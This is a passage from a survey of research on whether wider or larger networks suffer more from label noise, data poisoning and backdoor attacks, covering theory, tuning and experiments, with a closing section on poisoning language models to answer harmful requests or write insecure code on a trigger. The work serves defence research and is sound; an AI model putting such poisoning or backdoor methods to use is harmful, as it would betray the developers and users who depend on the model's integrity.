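Liu and Lu also found that the networks had learned the rule as well as memorising answers. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights, the network was almost perfectly accurate, even after training with 80% false labels. But addition follows an exact rule that leaves a simple pattern in the weights, so the same filtering may not separate rule from memorisation in networks trained on photographs.

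*TPV* (2025), named after "test prediction variance", measured the effect of noise directly by fine-tuning pretrained MobileNetV2 image networks of several widths on CIFAR-100 with random noise added to their numerical targets. The variance caused by the noise fell as width grew, the opposite of the random features prediction. However, the noise was mild, and the networks started from weights that already worked well.

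In language models, noise can also make training itself fail. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) inserted random tokens into training text and counted how often the loss diverged. Larger models diverged more often, mainly because they were deeper. Widening a 10-layer model from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions had little effect, whereas a 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs with 5% noise. These results do not show how well the models that trained successfully would generalise.

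### Benign overfitting: fitting false labels without much harm

Separate theoretical work goes further and proves that some models can fit every false label and still predict almost as well as possible, which researchers call benign overfitting. Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved this for the maximum-margin classifier, the linear rule that separates the two classes of training examples by the widest gap. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this rule if training continues long enough.

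In their model, each input is a point in p dimensions, scattered around a centre μ for one class and −μ for the other. An adversary may flip labels with an overall probability of at most η, and may concentrate the flips wherever they do most harm. The adversary chooses this rule before seeing the training set, however. With n training examples, an allowed failure probability of order δ, and C a large constant that the theorem does not specify, the conditions on the data are:

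- **Dimension:** p is at least C times the larger of n‖μ‖² and n² ln(n/δ).
- **Separation:** ‖μ‖² is at least C ln(n/δ).
- **Noise rate:** η is at most 1/C.

The number of examples must also be at least C ln(1/δ). The classifier then fits all the training labels and satisfies

test error ≤ η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p),

where c is another constant. This counts errors against test labels with the same noise. On clean test labels the η disappears, so the error can be close to zero.

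This is possible because random inputs in high dimensions are almost at right angles to one another. Suppose every input has one shared feature, +1 or −1 according to its true class, and one private feature of size 3 that no other input has. A classifier that puts a weight of 1 on the shared feature classifies every clean example correctly. If one positive example is mislabelled as negative, a weight of −2/3 on its private feature brings its score to 1 − 2 = −1, which matches the false label. New inputs don't have that private feature, so the added weight doesn't affect their scores.

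In the proof, near-perpendicular inputs keep the losses on any two training examples within a constant factor of each other throughout training. Each example's effect on the weights depends on its loss, so a small minority of false labels can't dominate the updates. Without this bound, mislabelled examples would keep large losses and could make the classifier much less accurate.

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, extended the result to networks with one hidden layer and a smoothed version of the leaky ReLU. The conditions on the data are nearly the same, and the bound is

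test error ≤ η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)).

The network can have any number of hidden units, even one, and it need not be in the lazy regime. Its starting weights must be small, and smaller in wider networks, so that the first step of training moves them far from where they began. Frei, Cao and Gu's earlier guarantee also applied at any width, but it did not show that the network could fit the false labels. This guarantee shows that the network can fit them while its clean test error still approaches zero in some cases.

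### Why the guarantees and the final ascent are compatible

The theorems require far more dimensions than most data sets have. Even with C = 1 and δ = 0.05, 100 examples need about 76,000 dimensions and 60,000 examples need about 50 billion, whereas an MNIST image has 784 dimensions. Xue and colleagues' formula covers the opposite extreme, in which examples vastly outnumber input dimensions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires many more dimensions than examples, although data of fixed dimension are often more realistic.

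*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) replaces several of the earlier conditions with much milder ones for linear classifiers, but the dimension must still be large relative to the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) shows that flipped labels multiply the noiseless solution by a random number and add a component at right angles to it. When the classes are extremely far apart, that number is almost as likely to be negative as positive, so the classifier can point the wrong way.

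The theorems also allow only a small constant share of false labels, and C may be large, so they may not cover the 20% to 80% used in the final-ascent experiments. The guarantee for networks, like Ji and Telgarsky's, is only an upper limit on error, so error could still rise with width.

Chatterji and Long also found that test error could rise, in simulations of a linear classifier with 100 examples and 10% of the labels flipped. They kept 50 informative features and added uninformative ones, up to 3,000 features in total. In the more informative settings, test error dipped and then slowly rose, although the classifier fitted every training label throughout. When the number of informative features grew fast enough with the total, the error instead approached the 10% noise level. Unlike widening a network, adding dimensions to a linear model changes the data as well as the model.

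The error bound in *Deep lifts* (2026) does include a term that grows with width. The paper considers an adversary who sees all n training inputs and then shifts up to m of the numerical labels by a limited amount. For networks that fit the corrupted labels, the extra term is proportional to the width times m/n, because the proof uses additional width to memorise the false labels. If the share of false labels stays constant, the bound does not shrink to zero as the training set grows. This is also an upper bound, so it does not prove that error rises with width.

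## Would larger networks win again if training were retuned for each width?

Experiments on width usually vary the width of a network and hold the other training settings fixed. A penalty or learning rate that suits a narrow network may not suit a wide one, so test error can rise with width even if a well-tuned wide network would have had the lowest error. For some simple models with random label noise, theorems show that retuning restores the advantage of size. Nobody has settled the question for networks trained on poisoned data.

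### A penalty that fades with width

The random features model of Xue and colleagues shows how a fixed setting can bend the curve. The following calculation uses their formulas but does not appear in their paper. Let g be the width divided by the number of inputs, λ₀ the scaled ridge penalty and κ the noise-to-sample-size ratio. A very wide random layer stretches every input direction by about the same amount, g, so ridge regression multiplies the whole signal by

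s = 1/(1 + λ₀/g).

The model loses a fraction 1 − s of the signal and lets through a fraction s of the noise, which gives

risk ≈ (1 − s)² + s²κ.

Suppose κ = 1 and λ₀ = 100. At g = 100, s is 0.5 and the risk is 0.50. The risk rises to 0.83 at g = 1,000 and to 0.98 at g = 10,000, where the model is hardly better than one that always predicts zero. If λ₀ instead grows in proportion to g, the risk stays at 0.50 at all three widths, so the whole rise comes from the penalty weakening as the model widens.

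For a very wide layer, the best penalty is λ₀ = κg and the lowest possible risk is κ/(1 + κ). The full formulas also cover narrower layers. The table uses κ = 0.64, for which the risk under a fixed penalty was lowest at an intermediate width.

| Width ÷ inputs (g) | Risk with λ₀ = 0.2 | Best λ₀ | Risk with the best λ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.732 | 0.39 | 0.723 |
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.27 | 0.538 |
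| 1.5 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 0.569 | 2.0 | 0.416 |
| 10 | 0.613 | 5.9 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 63 | 0.391 |

With the best penalty, the risk keeps falling as width increases, and the widest model has lower risk than every model with the fixed penalty. Width still helps a little at the bottom of the table because a random layer stretches some directions more than others, and no single penalty is best for all of them. The stretching becomes more even as the layer widens.

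Xue and colleagues compared MNIST networks trained with and without weight decay, and described the penalty as lowering the amount of noise needed for a final ascent. This implies that enough noise produces an ascent even without the penalty, so a fading penalty is unlikely to explain every rise they saw.

### When tuning guarantees that size never hurts

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied linear models in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*. Each input consists of p independent standard normal numbers, and its label is a linear function of them plus Gaussian noise. A model of size d sees a random d-dimensional projection of the input and fits a ridge regression to n training examples. They proved that with the best penalty at each size, expected test error never rises as d grows towards p. The theorem holds for any finite number of examples, any noise level and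 any linear target.

The proof uses the singular values of the training data, which measure how strongly the examples cover each direction included in the model. At the best penalty λ, a direction with singular value v adds τ²/(v² + λ) to the error. Here τ² is the variance that the model cannot explain, which includes the label noise and the signal in the directions left out. Adding a direction to the model can't lower the existing singular values, so the old directions become no harder to estimate. The new direction adds its own estimation error, but a well-chosen penalty keeps this no larger than the signal lost by leaving the direction out.

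The best penalty falls with size in this model, because a larger model leaves less signal unexplained, but in Xue and colleagues' model it eventually rises. An experimenter therefore can't replace tuning with a single rule for rescaling the penalty.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, in a setting where double descent appears even with the original labels. When they used the best weight decay for each width, test error was "largely monotonic". No single weight decay was best at every width. The result supports retuning as a remedy for the peak in test error near the interpolation threshold, but these networks were trained on clean labels.

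For random features, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, proved a broader version. Their model can use any non-linear function and any target. Suppose it has k random features and n training examples, and split the target into components of size v₁, v₂ and so on. Let L_i, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the model learns component i, z the sum of the L_i, q the sum of their squares and σ² the noise variance. Slightly rearranged, their formula for the test error is

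[Σ (1 − L_i)(1 − L_i(k − z)/(k − q))v_i² + σ²] / [1 − (q(k − 2z) + z²)/(n(k − q))].

The formula gives a short proof. If we widen the model and then adjust the penalty until every L_i returns to its old value, the ratio (k − z)/(k − q) moves up towards 1, so the numerator falls. The fraction subtracted in the denominator shrinks, so the denominator rises. The error therefore falls or stays the same, and the best penalty for the wider model can only lower it further.

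The theorem proves a result about the formula rigorously, but Simon and colleagues derived the formula less rigorously, by assuming that the components behave like independent Gaussian variables. They found that its predictions closely matched experiments with 256 CIFAR-10 images. Their label noise is also Gaussian and unrelated to the inputs. Like Mei and Montanari, they multiply the ridge penalty by the number of features.

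Simon and colleagues also found that the best penalty depends on label quality. With the original labels of three standard image sets, kernel models did best with almost no penalty. When the researchers added label noise, fitting the training data almost exactly was no longer best. A penalty tuned on clean data would therefore be too weak for corrupted labels. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) reports a similar complication in adversarial training, where the best strength of the robustness penalty rose with width.

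### Why a fixed learning rate treats wide networks differently

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that under standard scaling, where one rate serves every layer, the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten across widths from 256 to 8,192. The networks had two hidden layers and were trained on CIFAR-10. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest, if training converged at all.

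A linear network with one input and n hidden units shows why. It computes

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + v_n u_n)x,

where the incoming weights u start at a size of about 1 and the outgoing weights v at about 1/√n. One step with a learning rate of 1 adds θu_i to each v_i and θv_i to each u_i, where θ depends on the error. The main change in the output is θ(u₁² + … + u_n²)x, or about θnx. A network of width 10,000 therefore moves 100 times as far in one step as a network of width 100.

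Dividing the learning rate by n stops this, but each u_i then moves by only about θ/n^1.5, which at width 10,000 is a millionth of θ. The network fits its data by adjusting the outgoing weights while its features barely change, much as in the lazy regime. With a single learning rate, a wide network can therefore become unstable if the rate is high, or fail to learn features if it is low.

Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, gives each layer its own scaling. It grew out of *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), a study of which scalings let very wide networks keep learning features. In the example above, μP starts the outgoing weights at a size of 1/n, divides their learning rate by n and multiplies the learning rate of the incoming weights by n. Both layers then change the output by about θx per step at any width.

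The choice of scaling can change whether wider or narrower networks do better, even on ordinary data. In the *Tensor Programs V* experiments, standard scaling with a high learning rate made wider models strictly worse. With a low rate, wider models did better until the pattern broke down at width 2,048. Under μP, wider models fitted the training data at least as well throughout training, apart from a brief exception in a test that ran from width 256 to 32,768. These comparisons measured training loss, which reflects how well a network fits its data, not how well it resists false labels.

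Wang and colleagues' learning rate seems to have worked at every width on clean data, but it could still affect how a wide network responds to poisoned data. A network that learns new features might fit corrupted images differently from one that relies on its starting features, and the best rate for clean data may not be the best for poisoned data.

### What recent work changes about μP

The theory behind μP predicts that under standard scaling, a learning rate that falls more slowly than 1/n makes training unstable at large width n. In practice, the best rates often fall only about as fast as 1/√n. Haas, Bordt and colleagues traced this discrepancy to the loss function in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025). They proved that under cross-entropy, the outputs can grow without limit while the hidden layers remain stable and keep learning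 features. Squared error has no such intermediate regime. This might partly explain why Xue and colleagues saw a final ascent at lower noise with squared error, though no one seems to have tested the connection.

Adjusting the learning rate for width can also weaken weight decay. In AdamW, a common training method for language models, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. For this method, μP lowers η in the hidden layers as they widen, so if λ stays fixed, a network 16 times as wide would get one sixteenth of the decay per step in those layers, much like the fading penalty in the ridge example. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that learning rates carry over well between widths only if the decay does not shrink in this way. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) describes one remedy, which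 is to raise λ by the same factor that μP lowers η.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, asked which parts of μP matter when training a Transformer with AdamW. They tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and a standard scaling that divides every learning rate by the width. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from giving a higher learning rate to the embedding layer, which converts tokens into numbers. They also note that the theory assumes far fewer training steps than hidden units, whereas real training runs have far more steps than hidden units.

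By late 2026, μP was useful for carrying a learning rate from one width to another, but researchers disagreed about why it works. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) covers only linear networks. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the best rate still depends on the length of training, and the rate may not carry over to a different data set. Most importantly for poisoned data, *Tensor Programs V* lists weight decay and dropout among the settings that μP does not transfer, because the right amount of regularisation depends on both the model and the data. An experimenter using μP would still have to tune these at every width.

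### Tuning when the data cannot be trusted

The theorems on ridge regression assume that the learner uses the best penalty. In practice the learner has to find it by comparing errors on validation examples, and a learner with poisoned training data may have no clean examples.

A learner can still tune on a validation set whose labels have been flipped at random. Suppose the set has two classes and a fraction β of its labels is flipped, with β below one half. A network with clean accuracy a is expected to score β + (1 − 2β)a on it. With β = 0.1, networks with clean accuracies of 90% and 95% would be expected to score 82% and 86%, so the better network still scores higher. Because the difference has shrunk, the learner needs a larger validation set, but it doesn't have to be clean. However, if an attacker has altered the validation images in the same way as the training images, the network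 that has best learned the poison may get the highest score.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, gave the learner a small trusted validation set and assumed the attacker knew how the learner would use it. The learner chose the penalty that minimised the validation loss, while the attacker chose poisoned examples to make the resulting model as bad as possible. The experiments covered logistic regression and deep networks, on data including MNIST and CIFAR-10. A low fixed penalty left models vulnerable, and a high one reduced accuracy when there was no attack. The tuned penalty rose as the attacker added more poison, and models that used it were more robust to the attack.

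Carnerero-Cano and colleagues concluded that studies with fixed penalties make models look more vulnerable than they are. This supports the suspicion that retuning would flatten the poisoned width curve, although they compared penalties rather than widths. Other learners could tune without knowing the attacker's poison. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes defenders who plant their own backdoor in a model, then search for the defence settings that best remove it, repeating the search for each network design. This works to the extent that the real attack resembles the planted one.

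An attacker who knows the penalty in advance can also compensate for it. In linear regression, Hoang used a single unrestricted example to move the solution anywhere, and such an example can cancel the effect of a ridge penalty too. Retuning after the attack would change the solution but would not necessarily recover a good one.

Nor do the monotonicity theorems cover errors that an attacker places deliberately. Consider an invented example with two features. Nine training examples have features (1, 0) and the correct label 1. A poisoned example has features (0, 1) and the label 3, although its true label is 0. Test inputs are equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1). A model that sees only the first feature makes no errors if it has no penalty. A model that sees both has weights 9/(9 + λ) and 3/(1 + λ), so its mean squared error is

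½[(λ/(9 + λ))² + (3/(1 + λ))²].

Even the best penalty, about 7.5, leaves an error of about 0.17. A weak penalty lets the model fit the poison, and a strong one shrinks the correct weight. The larger model loses here because the smaller one happens to lack the corrupted feature, so we can't infer from this example how often this occurs in networks. But it shows that tuning one penalty can't always restore the advantage of size.

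Nakkiran and colleagues found a related failure without an attacker. Tuned ridge regression did worse with two training examples than with one. In their example, noise affected only one of two input directions, so a single penalty again had to suit both the clean direction and the noisy one.

### A width sweep that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would use one network design and change only its width, over a range as large as Wang and colleagues' 10 to 100,000. The experimenter would train every width on the same poisoned images in four ways:

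- with all settings fixed, to reproduce the original curve;
- with μP and a matching adjustment to weight decay, but no further tuning;
- with the learning rate, weight decay and training time retuned at each width on clean validation data;
- with the same retuning on poisoned validation data.

The experimenter would have to decide beforehand which settings to tune. If these included the share of weights held at zero, tuning could switch off most of a wide network's units and make it act like a narrow one, so with a perfect search it could hardly do worse than the narrow one. Every width should also get the same number of trials, and the best value should not lie at the edge of the range searched. Nine widths, five learning rates, five strengths of weight decay and three random starts would take 675 training runs for a single training time, which is feasible for small MNIST networks.

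If the poisoned curve rose with width under fixed settings but not after retuning on clean validation data, the settings would explain the rise. If it still rose after retuning, that would be much better evidence that width itself does harm. If retuning worked only with clean validation data, the advantage of size would depend on having data the attacker could not reach.

The experimenter should then repeat the sweep with new poison made for each tuned network, keeping the attacker's budget the same. If test error falls with width under shared poison but rises under tailored poison, that would suggest that the attacker gains more from a larger network than the learner does. Runs with clean data and with random label flips would show whether either pattern is specific to deliberate attacks. With 10,000 test images and an error rate near 10%, each measurement has a standard error of about 0.3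 percentage points, so a half-point rise in error could easily be chance.

No published study appears to have run this sweep.

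## Does spare capacity make a hidden backdoor possible?

Even a perfect width sweep of this kind would miss a backdoor, because it measures error on clean images, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. In *BadNets* (2017), an early demonstration on MNIST, the backdoored network's error rate on clean images was 0.03 percentage points lower than the original network's. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) trained six networks on CIFAR-10 with five different amounts of poison. Clean accuracy never moved by more than 0.6 points, while the attack success rate ranged from 0.4% to almost 100%.

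Clean accuracy can improve as a backdoor attack gets stronger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) derives this for linear models and reports the same pattern in ResNet-18. A U-shaped curve in clean test error is therefore evidence only about indiscriminate poisoning. A backdoored network must learn both the ordinary task and the attacker's rule, so larger networks may be easier to backdoor because they have room for both.

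### Learning two classifiers in one

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a theorem that formalises this suspicion. In its model, a true classifier h\* labels every input +1 or −1, and the learner chooses from a class H of classifiers that includes h\*. The attacker picks a target label t and a trigger, which changes an input without changing its true label. The attacker takes m random examples whose true label is not t, adds the trigger, labels them t and puts them in the training set. The learner chooses a classifier in H with the lowest training error.

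The attack succeeds if it meets two conditions:

- Some classifier in H fits every clean and every poisoned example.
- However many clean examples the learner has, with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen classifier gives the label t to at least a fraction 1 − ε of new triggered inputs whose true label is not t.

With enough clean examples, the classifier is also accurate on ordinary inputs. It is in effect two classifiers in one, and memorisation capacity measures the room for the extra one.

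Take k separate, non-empty sets of inputs, X₁ to X_k. The class H can memorise them on top of h\* if, for every choice of labels b₁ to b_k, it contains a classifier ĥ such that

ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i, and ĥ(x) = h\*(x) with probability 1 for clean inputs x.

The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. For a backdoor, the only sets that matter are those the attacker can reach by adding a permitted trigger to examples of the non-target class.

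A successful attack exists if the capacity on these triggered inputs is at least 1, but no attack can meet the conditions if it is zero. A successful attack needs on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples, where V is the VC dimension of H. With V = 100, ε = δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, that is about 2,060 examples. The number does not depend on how many clean examples the learner has, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models.

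### A classifier with room to spare and one without

A linear classifier can hide a backdoor in a feature that clean data don't use. Suppose there are two features, x₁ and x₂. In clean data, x₂ is always 0, and x₁ lies between 1 and 3 for positive examples and between −3 and −1 for negative ones. The trigger sets x₂ to 1. The score x₁ − 4x₂ has the right sign for every clean input because x₂ is 0, but a triggered positive example such as (2, 1) scores −2 and is classified as negative. The score x₁ is equally accurate on clean data and classifies the same example as positive. The class of linear classifiers can therefore give triggered inputs either label without losing accuracy on clean data, so its capacity is at least 1.

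In general, if the clean data occupy only s of the d dimensions and a margin separates the classes, the capacity is at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, the attack works even if the attacker does not know which dimensions the data occupy.

Suppose the clean data are spread evenly over a disc, and the true boundary is a line through its centre. The learner can choose only lines through the centre, so it can change labels only by rotating the boundary. A rotation of 10° mislabels 10/180 of the disc, or 5.6% of clean examples. Manoj and Blum proved that the capacity is zero for linear classifiers of this kind whenever the clean data fill a convex region, excluding the points exactly on the true boundary.

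The impossibility result counts an attack as successful only if the classifier agrees with h\* on clean inputs with probability 1. If triggered inputs make up one in 10,000 clean inputs, the capacity on them is therefore zero. A flexible classifier could still mislabel all of them, and its clean accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. The theorem rules out attacks that must keep clean error arbitrarily low, but a real attacker only needs the loss of accuracy to go unnoticed.

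### Why capacity is not the same as size

Memorisation capacity can be anywhere from zero to the VC dimension. For example, linear classifiers through the origin with d inputs have d parameters and a VC dimension of d. Their memorisation capacity is zero if the data fill a ball around the origin, and d if the clean data consist of a single point at the origin. Parameter count and VC dimension depend only on the class of classifiers, but memorisation capacity also depends on the data and the true classifier.

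A larger class sometimes has more capacity. Manoj and Blum consider classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 that may change sign at most d times, where the true classifier changes sign s times. Singling out one point takes two extra sign changes, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. With s = 2, the capacity is at least 4 for d = 10 and at least 49 for d = 100.

Capacity, as defined, can stay the same as a neural network gets wider. It can't fall on the same data, because a wide network can switch off its extra units and copy a narrow one. But a network's output changes continuously with its input, so if it mislabels a triggered input, it also mislabels a small region around that input, unless the score there is exactly zero. If clean inputs can fall in every such region, the network makes errors on clean data, and its capacity is zero at any width. A wider network might make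 the region smaller and the errors rarer, which would help a real attacker, but its capacity would still be zero.

The theorems also do not predict that attack success rises with size. A capacity of 1 lets an attacker plant one backdoor, and a capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success grows with the VC dimension. For a network that can fit any labelling of its training set, the guarantee requires more poisoned examples than there are training examples. Manoj and Blum note that arguments of this type cannot explain how neural networks generalise, so their framework does not automatically cover deep learning.

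### Adversarial training and filtering as defences

Limiting the norm of the weights can expose a backdoor even when there are spare dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the clean classes by a margin γ, the trigger moves an input by at most γ, and the learner requires every training example to score at least 1 on the correct side with a weight norm of at most 1/γ. A clean negative example must then score −1 or less, while its triggered copy, labelled positive, must score 1 or more. The trigger must therefore change the score by at least 2, but the norm limit allows a change of at most γ × 1/γ = 1. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted classifier fits the training set, and the learner can take this failure as a warning. The argument holds for any number of input dimensions, which fits Neyshabur and colleagues' view that the norm of the weights matters more than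 their number.

Adversarial training works on a similar principle. A robust classifier must give an input and its triggered copy the same label, but the poisoned training set gives them different ones. Manoj and Blum proved a guarantee for a learner who knows the permitted triggers, has enough data and can minimise the robust training error. The learner will either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or find that the error stays high and reject the data. The proof assumes that the robust error has a finite VC dimension, and the minimisation may be computationally infeasible.

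They tried this on MNIST with one small convolutional network. The results below are for the target digit 0, and results for the other nine digits were similar.

| Poisoned share of training set | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Clean test error, ordinary training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
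| Clean test error, adversarial training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Robust training error, adversarial training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the backdoor and only slightly reduced clean accuracy. The rising robust training error would also have alerted a learner who expected about 9%. But the trigger stayed within the radius covered by training, so the experiment did not test triggers outside it. It also used only one network size.

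The other defence is to filter out the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum proved that filtering and robust learning are nearly equivalent when a limited share of the data is poisoned. If that share is at most a third, minimising the robust error after a good enough filter gives a robust classifier. If it is at most a sixth, a method that learns robustly despite the poison can serve as a filter, by splitting the data in half, training a classifier on each half, and deleting the examples in each half that the other half's classifier gets wrong.

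### Backdoor success against network size

In experiments on image classifiers, larger networks are often easier to backdoor, but mainly when little of the training data is poisoned. The attack success rates in *Check Your Other Door!* show how much the amount of poisoned data matters.

| Network | 0.1% poison | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.5% | 72.3% | 85.1% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
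| ResNet34 | 0.8% | 66.5% | 91.0% | 91.8% | 99.6% |
| ResNet50 | 53.6% | 87.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| WideResNet34 | 84.9% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 87.0% | 95.8% | 96.5% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| VGG19 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

With 0.1% of the training images poisoned, or about 50 images, the attack almost always failed on the two smallest ResNets but usually succeeded on WideResNet34. At 3%, it worked on every network. Parameter count does not explain the whole ranking, because DenseNet121 is usually smaller than ResNet18, and VGG19 is usually larger. Comparing ResNet34 with WideResNet34 is the closest to a test of width alone, although the two also arrange their layers differently.

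*Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar gap between pretrained networks fine-tuned on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After ten passes through data with 5% poison, the attack succeeded on 41.6% of triggered images with ResNet18 and 72.0% with ResNet50. With 15% poison, the rates were 88.0% and 94.4%. ResNet50 was also more accurate on clean images, so someone choosing by clean accuracy would have picked the more vulnerable network. Spare capacity depends on training as well as size. Longer training made both networks more vulnerable, while in simpler classifiers some settings, often with strong regularisation, kept clean accuracy high and made the backdoor fail.

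Two other studies suggest a threshold. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) attacked models trained to match pictures with captions. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked at 5 million and worked reliably at 30 million. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) used three vision transformers with 12 blocks each and widths of 192, 384 and 768. Poisoning 1% of the data failed on the two narrower models, so the study raised the share to 10% to test a defence. Because the number of blocks was constant, this is better evidence about width than a comparison of ResNets, though the number of attention heads grew with the width.

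The most controlled comparison of network widths found no effect on attack success. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained eight small networks on CIFAR-10 to imitate a ResNet-18, and narrowed only their last block, which reduced the parameter count from 11.17 million to 3.01 million. Attack success stayed between 99% and 100%. Because the attack almost always succeeded at every width, the result does not show whether width would matter with less poison.

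In one paper, however, the larger network was harder to backdoor. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports attack success on CIFAR-10 of 87.77% with ResNet-18 and 70.76% with ResNet-34. That attack corrupts the rounding of a finished network's weights instead of its training data, and the larger network was deeper, not wider. Architecture can also matter more than size. *IU* (2026) reports higher attack success on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18, but lower success on a vision transformer, probably because the attack was prepared using a convolutional network.

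*SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of backdoor attacks on image classifiers, concludes that models with more capacity and more weights are more vulnerable. The evidence supports this as a tendency when little of the training data is poisoned. No study in this report used little poison and varied only the network's width, over a wide range, while retuning the training at each width.

Such a study would also have to control how far the network learns new features. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a model with one trainable quadratic feature. When poisoned examples are rare and the model learns no features, an attack's success depends on πα², where π is the poisoned share of one class and α is the strength of the trigger. If the model has learned a feature aligned with the trigger, success depends on πα⁴. To succeed as often with a hundredth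 of the poison, an attacker therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong without feature learning, but only about 3.2 times as strong with the aligned feature. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π².

Seddik and Seddik then trained the same network in both ways on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. At every share of poisoned data they tried, the backdoor worked with a weaker trigger when the network learned features. Widening a network could therefore make a backdoor harder to plant under a scaling that makes wide networks lazy, but would not under μP.

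## Do larger language models suffer more from poisoned data?

Language models range from tens of millions to tens of billions of parameters, a much wider range than the image classifiers in the backdoor experiments. Whether larger models suffer more depends on what is measured. They usually learn poisoned behaviour at least as readily as smaller ones, but in one set of experiments they lost more of it in later training. Their predictions on clean text may also worsen by a larger percentage, but no published study appears to show a large model doing worse on clean text than a small one poisoned at the same rate.

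Developers train language models in stages, and an attacker can poison the data used in any stage. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a huge corpus, mostly taken from the web. Fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions or do a particular job. Almost all the studies compare models by total parameter count, so width and depth change together. In pretraining studies, the amount of training text usually changes too.

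### Learning bad behaviour during fine-tuning

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest comparison. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0% to 2% were harmful. The harmful examples taught a model to answer dangerous requests, to show a political bias, or to write insecure code when a trigger was present. An automated judge scored each model's answers from 0 to 1, and Bowen and colleagues subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards.

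They then estimated how the learned score changed with the logarithm of model size, comparing models within the same series. The table gives the results after five passes through the data. The middle column shows the estimated change in the score for a tenfold increase in size, assuming the original estimates used natural logarithms. The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if size had no effect.

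| Poisoned behaviour | Trend per unit of log size | Extra score for a model 10 times as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Backdoor in code | 0.024 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The trend for the backdoor could be chance, but the other two trends probably aren't. Part of the trend for harmful requests may reflect ability rather than susceptibility. The judge gave higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so if poisoning makes a small and a large model comply equally often, the large one can still score higher because its answers are better. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, or that their safety training may be easier to undo.

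In one series, Google's Gemma-2, larger models learned less from the poisoned data. For political bias, the estimated downward trend was more than three times as steep as the average upward trend. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma-2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the trend may be due to a weak small model rather than robust large ones. Without Gemma-2, the upward trend was statistically significant for all three behaviours after five passes.

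Earlier evidence was also mixed. According to Bowen and colleagues, Wan and colleagues poisoned three sizes of one model in 2023. An attack meant to make the models misread negative reviews as positive succeeded about 40% of the time on the 770-million-parameter model and nearly always on the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter models. But when the attack was meant to ruin performance on other tasks, the largest model was affected least.

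Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, found no clear effect of size. They fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones, which taught the model to insert a chosen name, place, animal or year during a certain writing task. Across 864 combinations of model, task and attack design, the rank correlation between size and attack success was a statistically insignificant 0.05 after they allowed for the other factors. The length of the text and the number of times the inserted word appeared in each poisoned example mattered far more.

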